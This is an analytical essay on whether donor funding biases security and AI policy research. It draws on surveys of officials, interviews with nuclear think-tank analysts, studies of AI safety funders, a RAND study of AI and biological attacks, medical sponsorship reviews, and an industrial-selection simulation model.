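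As a small trial, they read 75 research requests that the State Department had sent to undergraduates. Of these, 84 percent called for descriptive, historical or qualitative work and 12 percent for quantitative skills, which fits the survey quite well. The department may have asked for easier work because students were going to do it. Only three of the 75 requests concerned war or terrorism. The same exercise would be worth doing for AI, because an official may sincerely praise independent research on military AI while the office spends its whole budget on studies of how to buy it faster.

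### What officials use research for

The 2017 survey helps explain why donors fund think tanks. Ninety-five percent of officials called think-tank reports very or somewhat important to their jobs, compared with 65 percent for scholarly articles and 49 percent for academic books. In 2022, 29 percent of officials surveyed had held a position at a think tank or private foundation.

Some officials want research mainly to support policy. In 2017, 33 percent of officials surveyed thought it very important to seek out academic research "to provide external support for policy", while 26 percent thought it very important for evaluating a policy's impact. The quoted phrase is ambiguous, since a careful official might check whether outside experts back an idea before adopting it. But an official who has already decided will look for studies that support the decision, and an institute that wants readers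 in government has a reason to supply them.

In a 2017 experiment, TRIP also told each official that 52, 74 or 93 percent of international relations experts had concluded that an unnamed policy would benefit the United States, with the figure assigned at random. Of the officials told 52 percent, 27 percent said this would make them more likely to support the policy. That share rose to 56 percent among those told 74 percent, and to 77 percent among those told 93 percent.

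Officials who reason like this are counting experts, but the count is reliable only to the extent that the experts' views are statistically independent, and the question gave officials no way to judge that. The question was also hypothetical, so the answers may exaggerate how much a head count would sway someone making a real decision. Still, the answers suggest that a donor can influence officials by increasing the number of experts on one side, even if no expert changes their mind.

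Officials may already discount what think tanks tell them. In 2022, 72 percent of officials surveyed thought think-tank researchers should advocate publicly, and a third approved of their lobbying Congress. Officials who hold these views probably don't expect every report to be neutral.

### Too remote or too close

Desch believes academic security experts have drifted too far from policy. In a passage from his book that the Cato Institute quotes, he blames "the privileging of complex methods and universal models" over engagement with substantive issues. Universities promote people for journal articles, and the journals favor technique, so young scholars learn to write for one another.

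In a late 2019 survey of international relations scholars at American universities and colleges, about 70 percent of respondents said they had worked for or with an organisation that affects policy, most often the US government. A majority said they had done this kind of work at least several times a year over the previous five years. The researchers emailed 5,251 scholars, and 971 of them, or 18 percent, answered at least one question.

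Scholars who enjoy such work were probably more likely to reply. To check, the researchers looked at who had written for The Monkey Cage, a political science blog then at The Washington Post. Twenty-one percent of respondents had, compared with 12 percent of all scholars on the list. Correcting for this difference barely changed the results, although writing for a blog is an imperfect measure of interest in advising the Pentagon.

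Much of the contact was also fairly light. Sixty-nine percent had given interviews or appeared in the media and 63 percent had written opinion pieces or blog posts, while 41 percent had written policy briefs and 19 percent had held a full-time policy job. Desch could reasonably reply that a television interview isn't research an official can use.

Other writers worry that scholars are too close to power. Adam Elkus, who writes about strategy, warned in 2015 that pursuing relevance leads scholars to cater to the whims of senior officials. Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, whom Egeland and Pelopidas quote, argue that institutions that support the existing nuclear order get funding, political support and "policy relevance", while those that deviate from it do not.

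The encyclopedia article *Social Science and US Foreign Affairs* says that American social scientists mostly supported their country's foreign policy because they shared officials' values, rather than because of state coercion or money. Officials and funders could still have favored scholars who already agreed with them.

In the 2019 survey, 36 percent of scholars worried that colleagues who engage with policy distort their beliefs to please officials, and 29 percent disagreed. Yet fewer than 5 percent said they had tempered or withheld their own views because a sponsor might disapprove. Scholars probably notice the fault more readily in others, and many of those who only gave interviews probably had no sponsor to please. A less likely explanation is that a few people visibly distort their views often.

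Much of the dispute is about whether officials are good judges of what scholars should study. The treatment of research on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet after a nuclear war, is a reason to doubt that they are. When Avey and Desch asked for examples of useless research, one official named this theory, called its inventor an "idiot" and described it as a way to defeat President Reagan's policies. In the 1980s NATO administrators had agreed to stall funding for studies of the subject, according to historical research that Egeland and Pelopidas cite. The science was unsettled, which was a reason to do more of it, and a country that planned to use nuclear weapons had an obvious interest in knowing whether the smoke would ruin its own harvests.

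The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded all three surveys of officials through an initiative called "Bridging the Gap". A donor that wants scholars and officials to work more closely has good reason to pay for a survey of what prevents that. No one seems to have spent a similar amount on asking officials how often experts tell them what they want to hear.

### Nuclear analysts and their funders

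In their 2022 journal article, *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas asked whether money from organisations with a stake in nuclear weapons limits what think tanks say about those weapons. They took the top 40 institutes for foreign policy and the top 40 for defence from a University of Pennsylvania ranking, which gave 53 institutes because many appeared in both lists. They dropped seven that published too little about their funding, and Transparency International because of its narrow subject. Of the remaining 45, 58 percent listed money from companies involved in making or maintaining nuclear weapon systems, 91 percent from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, and 56 percent from both.

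These percentages don't quite match the article's statement that all 45 institutes took such money. Adding 58 to 91 and subtracting the 56 percent in both groups gives 93 percent, or 42 institutes. The abstract's "effectively all" fits the numbers better. The other three may be state bodies that list no donations, since nine of the 45 were parts of governments or formally linked to them, including all five Russian and Chinese institutes.

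The figure for governments is less alarming than it looks. Egeland and Pelopidas counted funding from 39 governments, including every NATO member, so a Danish foreign ministry grant for work on fisheries would have put an institute in this group. They left out money from research councils and aid agencies. That exemption would cover their own funder, the European Research Council, which spends European Union money, and most EU members belong to NATO. The exemption is reasonable because panels of scientists choose the council's grants, but a stricter or looser rule would have produced a different percentage.

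Lockheed Martin funded 14 of the 45 institutes. CSIS, the top-ranked defence think tank, reported receiving between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 companies in the nuclear weapons business in one financial year.

In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas studied the effects of the funding by interviewing nine current or former think-tank analysts and four people who had managed grants. Two of the managers had worked for governments that rely on deterrence, one worked for a defence contractor and one for a foundation.

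Four analysts described direct interference. One had resigned after a director cancelled a whole research project and attributed the cancellation to pressure from the main funder. Another's think tank had gone bankrupt when its largest donor, a government under the American nuclear umbrella or a similar guarantee, suddenly withdrew. This analyst was sure the donor had withdrawn because the institute criticised nuclear deterrence. A third said that a funder had got several people disinvited from an event, and that colleagues had quietly suppressed work on a sensitive topic. Early in the fourth analyst's career, managers had told them to avoid their own area of expertise because a big funder found it controversial.

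Self-censorship was far more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and all nine considered it a problem for the field. One analyst, when asked about ever avoiding a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, answered "all the time". The analysts disagreed about whether the usual remedy, having many donors, helps. One thought it increased freedom, while another said that donors with conflicting views forced them to water down every argument until it was banal. A third had a single dominant funder but felt fairly secure because the funder could not easily pull out.

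The grant managers were frank about their motives. The contractor's manager gave grants to improve the company's brand and in the hope that recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. The manager had little interest in the research and would "read peer reviewed articles and books" for serious analysis. The manager added that companies sometimes used public relations agencies to quietly pay experts to take a position. The former foreign ministry manager said the government's main deterrent against disloyal recipients was the prospect of no further funding. The manager from a nuclear-armed state's defence ministry said that funding potential critics was a good option for anyone who didn't want a debate. Rival factions within that government had backed different think tanks in their quarrel over Iran's nuclear programme.

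Egeland and Pelopidas rank filtering above censorship and self-censorship because think tanks get much of their money through contracts for specified work. One analyst called their former employers "totally un-ideological" and thought they would happily have defended disarmament if there had been much money in it. An interviewee with more than 15 years in leading positions said governments find it easiest to fund institutes full of former officers and officials who will help justify existing policy. The interviewee said they had kept their integrity but had probably lost some donors as a result. Philosophers and economists have modelled how funding can bias a field even when everyone in it is honest.

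### How far to trust thirteen interviews

Nine analysts are too few to show how common self-censorship is. Even if Egeland and Pelopidas had chosen all nine at random, seven admitting to it would be compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 97 percent. They chose only some at random and also used snowball sampling, in which interviewees suggest other people to interview. Somebody who left a think tank in anger is likely to know others who did the same, and a contented analyst may have less reason to agree to an interview with researchers who study conflicts of interest.

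Faulty memory makes these accounts less reliable. People remember a cancelled project longer than the many that went ahead. They also rely on explanations they can't check. For example, a director who cancels a weak project may blame the donor out of kindness. Self-censorship is even harder to recall accurately, because an analyst who never proposed a study may have had several reasons and now remember only the most interesting one.

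These weaknesses affect some conclusions more than others. One well-documented case is enough to show that donors sometimes interfere, and the managers' statements are more credible because the managers were admitting to something discreditable. But the interviews can't show that filtering has a larger effect than self-censorship across the field, because that would require knowing which analysts would have succeeded under other funders.

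Egeland and Pelopidas say their evidence makes the influence of funding plausible, and they do not claim to have proved it. But they also suggest that readers should arguably treat think tanks that accept large sums from interested parties as public relations operations. That advice goes well beyond what a survey of donor lists and thirteen interviews can support, and it would lump careful institutes with careless ones.

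Almost all the think-tank analysts interviewed admitted to self-censorship, but fewer than one in twenty university scholars did in the 2019 survey. Part of the difference is probably real, since a tenured professor keeps their salary when a sponsor leaves and a think-tank analyst may not. Part of it comes from the method, because people admit more after an hour of discussing donor pressure with an interviewer than they do on an online form, and some may exaggerate. The true rate for think tanks could be well below what the interviews suggest, though it is unlikely to be as low as the rate for university scholars.

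### Donor influence in AI research

Nobody appears to have published comparable interviews with AI policy analysts, perhaps partly because the obvious funders for such a study are the donors it would ask about. Some findings from the nuclear interviews should still apply to AI. A researcher on a one-year grant in either field has a reason to please whoever might renew it, and technology companies care about their brands as much as arms makers do.

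An analyst in the nuclear field told Egeland and Pelopidas that all the funders in their area had broadly the same view. This is less true of AI research, whose funders want different things. A chip maker wants to export, Anthropic wants export controls, and some AI-risk philanthropists would like the whole industry to slow down. An analyst who offends one funder may therefore be able to get money from another.

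The choice of funders is narrower within particular subjects. Research on how people might lose control of advanced AI depends heavily on a few philanthropies that already take the danger seriously. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might get funding from a technology company. An analyst who doubts both the danger and the companies' promises would have as few obvious funders as the Minerva study of AI predictions that the Pentagon cancelled.

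AI researchers' own comments about funders are mostly anecdotal. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a repost of Politico's reporting, quotes an anonymous biosecurity researcher in Washington who called the network around Open Philanthropy "an epic infiltration". Readers cannot weigh that remark without knowing whether the researcher had sought a grant or worked for a competitor. The remark also concerns other people's behaviour, much like the scholars' suspicions about their colleagues.

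Complaints from inside the AI safety movement are more specific, though often second-hand. Two researchers who published a critique of the study of existential risk in 2021 reported worries that their paper could endanger access to funding. They didn't know whether the worries were justified, but wrote that a field with such a chilling effect was neither free nor fair. One reader objected that people tend to start by saying such fears could be real and end up treating them as real. Others have heard colleagues complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety rules because the rules might hurt Anthropic.

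A member of Open Philanthropy's staff has replied that several grantees regularly criticise the leading AI companies, though such criticism is still too rare, and that some propose rules nearly all of those companies oppose. If this is accurate, it is good evidence that the donor does not punish criticism of the companies. It is weaker evidence about whether grantees feel free to criticise the donor, or to question the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

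A 2024 study of how the AI safety community recruits and works is more useful on filtering. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, whose research began at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examined online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They illustrate the process with an imagined computer science student whom nobody tells what to conclude. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, picks a career with the forums' help, and ends up building language models at a technology company.

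Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another and tie moral convictions to factual claims. Donors can strengthen several of these activities at once, as Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation did in 2022 when it funded organisations, research and media that spread the community's ideas. A think-tank programme officer who later wants to hire someone who understands AI risk will find many candidates with this background and fewer with any other.

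The study describes one community and deliberately leaves out its rivals, so it can't show that this route produces more uniform beliefs than a doctorate in economics or a career in the Air Force. Economists also give career advice and award prizes, though in AI safety fewer donors may pay for these activities and more of them may happen outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. A separate analysis of more than 6,000 papers found only fragile links between AI safety research and research on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination.

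### A survey of officials that a donor paid for

The nearest thing to a TRIP survey on AI is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026. It surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Eighty-seven percent worked or had worked for the US government. Sixty-three percent expected something like artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, by 2032. The median respondent put the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

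The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was a partner in the project. It campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. According to the report, supporters did not determine its conclusions, and there is no sign that anybody altered an answer. But a donor that helps launch a survey about losing control of AI can expect the results to keep that subject in the news. A different donor, such as a defence contractor, might have preferred a survey about how soon the United States will fall behind China.

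The sample also calls for caution because of who agreed to take part. More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so officials who think AI unimportant were probably underrepresented. According to the foreword, the sample's size was designed to ensure that respondents were "not overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample reduces only random error, not this kind of bias.

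Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also note that the respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, and take this as a sign that different groups have noticed the same leap in AI's abilities. They may be right, given how fast AI has improved. But people who work on AI policy tend to read the forecasters, so the respondents could also have taken their dates from them. The survey would have been more informative if it had asked respondents which forecasts they had read.

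A survey of AI policy researchers about their funders would need a better sample and a method that allows for people's reluctance to confess. The sample could include people on institutes' staff lists, former staff, and applicants whom donors had turned down. For the sensitive questions, the survey could use a list experiment, which doesn't require any individual to admit anything. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would see three harmless statements and say how many were true of them, without saying which. The other half would see the same three plus "I have dropped a topic because a funder might object". If the first group averaged 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30 percent had probably dropped a topic for that reason.

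Hiding individual answers this way makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, so the true figure behind the 30 percent estimate could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. Halving the margin would take 1,600 respondents in total, which is probably more than the number of people who study AI policy at American think tanks.

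## Comparing what researchers publish with who pays them

Anyone can check what analysts and donors say in interviews by comparing published work with funding records, a method that doesn't rely on memory or candour. Medical researchers have made such comparisons for decades. For AI, some groups have counted papers by subject and others have recorded who funds the institutes, but nobody appears to have combined these data for security research.

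### Which AI subjects get studied

The best-known count of policy papers by topic is in the *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), part of an annual compilation of data by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The report sorts papers from 2019 and 2020 into 17 topics. The papers came from 42 organisations according to the main text, and the appendix names 42 but gives the total as 36. The organisations include think tanks, university centres, campaign groups and companies. Innovation and technology was the most common main topic, followed by international affairs and security, then industry and regulation. Ethics, privacy and law enforcement were mostly side topics, and very few papers dealt mainly with democracy, energy or the environment.

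A newer count, in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), covers 55 organisations that published 284 papers in 2022, roughly three times as many as in 2018. The most common topic was industry and regulation, with 107 papers, followed by innovation and technology (90) and government and public administration (82). International affairs and security had 34, the same number as equity and inclusion. The topic totals sum to 551, so the average paper must have been counted under about two topics.

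Security dropped from second place to joint sixth, but the drop may reflect a change in which organisations were counted. The newer list is longer and includes four government agencies. About a quarter of the organisations on the older list, including CSIS, CNAS, CSET and the Hudson Institute, work mainly on foreign policy or defence, so the choice of organisations contributed a lot to security's high rank.

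Anyone who browses the big institutes' websites would probably conclude that they publish a lot about competition with China, chips and military use, and little about agreements between rivals. The AI Index's headings are too broad to confirm this. A paper on chip controls could go under international affairs, which covers trade, or under industry, which covers supply chains. Autonomous weapons are grouped with humanitarian aid, and human control over AI with data protection.

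Neither count records who paid for the papers, so neither can show whether funding explains the pattern. CSET, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, must have added to the security total. But Washington had also begun restricting Huawei, and officials wanted advice on what to do next. The donor, the government and events all drew researchers towards the same subject, and a count of papers can't show how much each contributed.

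Studies of technical research come closer to linking what researchers publish with the interests of those who pay them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies' safety research concentrated on training and testing models before release. The universities published a little over twice as many papers overall, but the gap was much wider on misinformation (53 to 8) and medicine (53 to 9). Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk.

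The universities neglected these subjects too. Papers on risky uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance and persuasion, made up 6 percent of the universities' output and 4 percent of the companies'. Commercial interest can explain the difference, but is a less convincing reason for both shares being so low. Access to data may matter more, since the companies hold the data on how people use their products. The comparison is based on employer, so a professor with a grant from Google counts as academic.

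*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half the social media papers in top journals had ties to industry through their researchers' earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Papers with ties also tended not to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. Social media companies would plausibly prefer that, but the association doesn't show whether their money changed what researchers studied or went to people who were already studying other topics.

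Some subjects get little research because they are hard to study. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that researchers can easily spot a model's openly prejudiced statements but struggle to measure subtler bias, let alone AI's effects on society. Security research has the same problem. An engineer can measure how often a drone's software misidentifies a tank, but no experiment will show whether such drones make a war over Taiwan more likely. A funder who wants results within a year may avoid the question about Taiwan even without preferring a particular answer.

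### Think tanks in the press on arms for Ukraine

The closest study of think tanks' conclusions is about weapons for Ukraine. *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, published by the Quincy Institute in 2023, counted mentions of 33 leading foreign policy think tanks in coverage of American military support for Ukraine by The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Of the 1,247 mentions in the eleven months from March 2022, 1,064 (85 percent) were of think tanks with money from the Pentagon or its contractors, and 147 (12 percent) were of think tanks without such money.

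The table adds averages to the published counts.

| Group | Think tanks | Mentions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence funding | 21 | 1,064 | 51 |
| No defence funding | 6 | 147 | 25 |
| Donors not disclosed | 6 | 36 | 6 |

The newspapers cited the defence-funded group seven times as often as the group without defence funding, but there were also three and a half times as many defence-funded think tanks. If journalists had picked at random from the 27 think tanks with known donors, 78 percent of the mentions would have gone to defence-funded ones, compared with the actual 88 percent. The average defence-funded think tank got about twice as many mentions as the average one without defence funding, but that comparison depends heavily on Human Rights Watch, which accounts for 118 of the 147 mentions in the group without defence funding.

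The defence-funded group is also mixed. It includes RAND, with 53 mentions, because RAND works for the Pentagon, although it refuses money from arms makers. It also includes the Carnegie Endowment, which has 109 mentions and gets less than 1 percent of its funding from defence contractors. None of the Carnegie mentions that the researchers read supported more military spending or arms sales. Without these two, the defence-funded share of all mentions falls from 85 to 72 percent.

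Counting mentions shows only who gets quoted, so the researchers also read ten recent publications from each leading think tank and the last ten press mentions of the five most quoted. Think tanks with substantial defence funding tended to favour sending more weapons and sometimes dismissed diplomacy, while those with little or none wrote more about Russian politics or war crimes. The brief quotes and summarises this material but doesn't score it, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

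Comparing funding with publications also can't show what caused a correlation between them. Human Rights Watch has a rule against taking money from industries it works on, so its mission explains both why it has no arms-industry funding and why it is interested in cluster bombs. The Quincy Institute acknowledges that it found a correlation, which doesn't show that funding led any scholar to a position they wouldn't otherwise have taken.

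The Heritage Foundation would make a better test. It was among the top recipients of defence money between 2014 and 2018 and later decided to refuse it, so a researcher could compare what it published about arms before and after. But many American conservatives were turning against aid to Ukraine at about the same time, so any change in Heritage's views might reflect that shift rather than its decision to refuse the money.

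### Medicine and energy

Medicine has far better data, because thousands of trials test nearly the same thing, whether a treatment works better than another one or than a placebo. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

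Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Companies may also compare their drug with a weak dose of a rival, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. An innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for large trials of products they already have reason to think will work.

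Trials that compare one company's drug with another's make the innocent explanation much less likely. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics and found that about 90 percent of the sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker had paid. Two drugs can't each be better than the other, so something other than the drugs' merits must have affected the results.

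University energy centres, like think tanks, write reports for policymakers. For *Favourability Towards Natural Gas Relates to Funding Source of University Energy Centres* (2022), Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp used software to score the tone of more than a million sentences in about 1,700 reports from 26 centres. Centres funded mainly by fossil fuel companies wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centres with less of this funding were more neutral about gas and more favourable towards solar and hydroelectric power.

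Comparing gas with renewables inside the same centre is a good design because it removes the effect of a centre's generally positive tone. But the result is a difference in tone, and there is no way to convert that into a number of changed findings. Selection is also hard to rule out. A centre that sets out to study gas will attract gas companies as donors and gas engineers as staff, and the engineers may have favoured gas long before the centre received any industry money.

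### Why the same comparison is hard for AI

It's clear which results of a drug trial favour its sponsor, but this is usually less clear for a report on AI security. A recommendation for stricter chip controls suits Anthropic and hurts Nvidia, and it's hard to say whether Lockheed Martin would welcome it. An institute may take money from all three kinds of company. There is also no agreed right answer to compare the report with, since nobody will know for years whether the controls slowed China's military.

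There are also too few reports for this comparison. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one in the Cochrane review (64 percent against 50), a study would need about 210 reports in each group. The AI Index found 34 papers on international affairs and security in all of 2022. Output has surely grown since then, but reports from one institute resemble one another because the same people write and edit them. If each institute contributed ten reports and their conclusions were even modestly correlated (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1), the study would need nearly 600 in each group.

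Readers often can't tell who paid for a report. CSIS told the Quincy Institute that it names the funder in reports with dedicated outside funding, but not in those it pays for from general support. One report paid for from general support, on American munitions stocks, recommended measures that would have increased military spending and didn't mention that CSIS takes money from arms makers.

Researchers who rely on acknowledgements will find less industry money than those who look for any financial tie. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) used acknowledgements to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Industry had funded 10 percent of those published between 2018 and 2022. They also cite an earlier study of journal papers on the ethics and social effects of AI, which found that 59 percent had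 an author with financial ties to a big technology firm. The two studies covered different papers, but much of the gap probably comes from their different measures of industry money.

An article can omit its authors' industry ties altogether. Casper and colleagues examined a 2024 article arguing that far-reaching AI rules should rest on strong evidence. Five of its seventeen authors had positions at companies that such rules might affect, including Meta, but the article listed only their universities. A later note said that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them. The other twelve authors had no such positions, as far as Casper and colleagues report, so the article would be hard to code as either industry or independent work.

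Ideology also complicates the comparison. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) traced citations among about 2 million policy documents from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. House committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the House and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did. Because donors also have political leanings, a study that ignored ideology could mistake a conservative institute's long-held view of China for the effect of its arms-industry funding.

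### RAND's study of AI and biological attacks

One RAND study looks like a counterexample to the claim that donors get the conclusions they want. Critics had accused AI-risk philanthropies of paying RAND to spread alarm, particularly about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons. In January 2024 RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. Small teams posing as attackers planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the groups.

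The strength of this evidence depends partly on who paid for the study. Open Philanthropy's two gifts to RAND in 2023 went partly into a research fund. The grant record lists the fund but not this study, so philanthropic support is likely but unproven. Either way, RAND published an unalarming result on its donor's favourite subject within months of the second gift, while presumably hoping for more funding. That is fairly good evidence against censorship, at least in this case.

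The RAND result is much weaker evidence against filtering. RAND still chose to study biological attacks, and a finding of "no difference yet" leaves room for further studies. The experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect. We don't know that the donor was disappointed, since someone who sincerely fears AI-made pathogens would be glad to learn that the danger hadn't arrived.

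OpenAI published its own experiment within days and got a similar result. In a study of 100 participants, its GPT-4 model gave at most a mild advantage, too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI had a reason to want its product to look safe, while RAND's donors supposedly wanted the opposite. When studies whose backers have opposing interests agree, funding is a less likely explanation for their results than it would be for either study alone.

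RAND has since published a more worrying assessment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that newer models could already meaningfully help people without specialist training, and that earlier assessments had been too quick to assume that hands-on skills can't be put into words. They examined what the models could explain but did not compare groups, so their work doesn't repeat the 2024 experiment with better models.

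The models had improved a great deal, which is a simpler explanation for the eventual alarm than the donor influence a critic could blame. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons, and OpenAI took similar precautions with one of its products in July. These safeguards cost money and annoy some legitimate users. AI companies do sometimes benefit from making their products sound powerful, but on this question people with a commercial reason to offer reassurance became more concerned at about the same time as those with a philanthropic reason for concern.

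### A study that would settle it

A convincing study of AI security research would start with questions that have clear answers and funders on both sides. Five might be enough:

- Should the United States tighten controls on chip exports to China?
- Should the developers of the most advanced models need a licence?
- Should the Pentagon buy autonomous weapons faster?
- Should Washington seek a binding agreement with Beijing on military AI?
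- Do current models make a biological attack substantially more likely?

Before reading any reports, the researchers would write down which answer each funder stands to gain from. They would then collect everything that a fixed list of institutes had published on the five questions since 2018, remove the names of authors, institutes and donors, and have at least two people score each report's answers separately. Kim and colleagues have assembled much of the material, but their data end in 2021 and include each think tank's ideology and revenue, not its donors. The researchers would have to identify the donors from tax filings, the Quincy Institute's tracker and the donors' own grant lists.

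The main comparison would follow the same people over time. For author a, question q and year t, the model could be

position(a, q, t) = usual view(a, q) + climate(q, t) + β × funder's interest(a, q, t) + error.

The usual view is what the author tends to think about the question, regardless of funder. The climate is anything that shifted all authors' views that year, such as a new model or a crisis. The funder's interest is +1 if the author's current funders would gain from a "yes", −1 if they would lose, and 0 if they are indifferent or divided. β measures how far an author moves towards a funder's preferred answer while funded by it. A β near zero would count against both censorship and self-censorship, at least for authors who change funders. β does not capture filtering, which would show up if an author's usual view predicted who got the next grant.

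This still leaves a problem, because researchers may apply to a donor when they are already coming round to its view. Awarding grants by lottery would solve it. New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have both used lotteries to choose among proposals that had passed a quality check. An AI-risk philanthropy could use one to fund half of 420 qualified applicants. At $200,000 each, the 210 grants would cost $42 million, about 4 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026.

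A year or two later, winners and losers would answer the five questions in short signed papers, with a fee for the losers so that they didn't drop out. If the winners had moved towards the donor's view and the losers hadn't, the grant would be the likely reason. Scores for agreement with a donor don't measure accuracy, so both groups should also make dated forecasts, for instance of how many advanced AI chips China will produce in 2029. Those forecasts would eventually show which group had been more accurate.

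The lottery can't show whom the donor had screened out beforehand. To find out, outsiders would need the donor's rejected proposals, which they would score for quality without seeing what conclusions the applicants expected to reach. The donor was filtering if it rejected sceptics of AI risk more often than believers with equally good proposals. The donor shouldn't pay for this review or choose the reviewers. A European research council would be a reasonable sponsor, since it has less at stake in American chip policy than the field's current funders.

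## How selective funding can bias a field of honest researchers

Philosophers of science don't have access to the proposals donors reject, so they have studied filtering by simulating how selective funding affects small communities of honest researchers. Holman and Bruner developed the best-known model, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), with a medical disaster in mind. Industrial selection is their name for the process in which a company funds researchers whose methods already favour its product, and those methods then spread.

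### The heart drugs

In the 1970s cardiologists knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning sign of sudden death, and some inferred that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could worsen the heart's rhythm and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged a drug by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more hopeful, and judged a drug by whether it suppressed the extra beats. Measuring suppression took days or weeks, whereas counting deaths took years and cost far more.

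The drug companies turned to Morganroth and Winkle. They organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should assess these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker there argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who stayed enthusiastic kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. By 1986 researchers without industry money were using the same quick measure. Morganroth's methods in 1986 were the same as in 1978, before he worked with the companies, so the companies were paying for views he already held.

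A government-funded trial finally counted the deaths. It compared only patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, so the treatment had worked for all of them by the quick measure. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final count as 63 of 755 against 26 of 743. Holman and Bruner cite one estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial, which suggests that the companies had not bought their opinions.

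Delayed publication may also have contributed to the harm. In a 1980 trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, 9 of 49 patients on the drug died, compared with only one on the placebo. The investigators attributed this to chance, the drug was dropped for commercial reasons, and they didn't publish the results until 1993, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Earlier publication might have warned doctors regardless of which measure Morganroth preferred. We therefore can't tell from this history how much of the harm came from selection, which is a good reason to study selection in a model that isolates it.

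### The model

Twenty researchers repeatedly choose between two actions. Action A is withholding the drug and action B is giving it. A is better, with a success rate of 0.5 against 0.45 for B. Each round has three steps:

1. Each researcher tries whichever action they currently think better, at first between 50 and 100 times, depending on how productive they are.
2. They count the successes and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They also use the results of colleagues they are in contact with.
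3. With a probability of 2 percent, one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives with random beliefs. The newcomer learns a method from somebody already in the field, and is more likely to learn it from a productive researcher, in proportion to output.

Methods differ because researchers count different things as success. Someone who counts suppressed heartbeats will record more successes for the drug than someone who counts survivors. Each researcher i therefore has personal success rates, drawn from bell curves around the true ones:

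pᵢ(A) ~ N(0.5, σ²) and pᵢ(B) ~ N(0.45, σ²).

Methods vary more when σ is larger. If σ is 0, everybody's results favour A in the long run. If σ is 0.05, about 24 percent of researchers use methods that make the drug look better than no drug.

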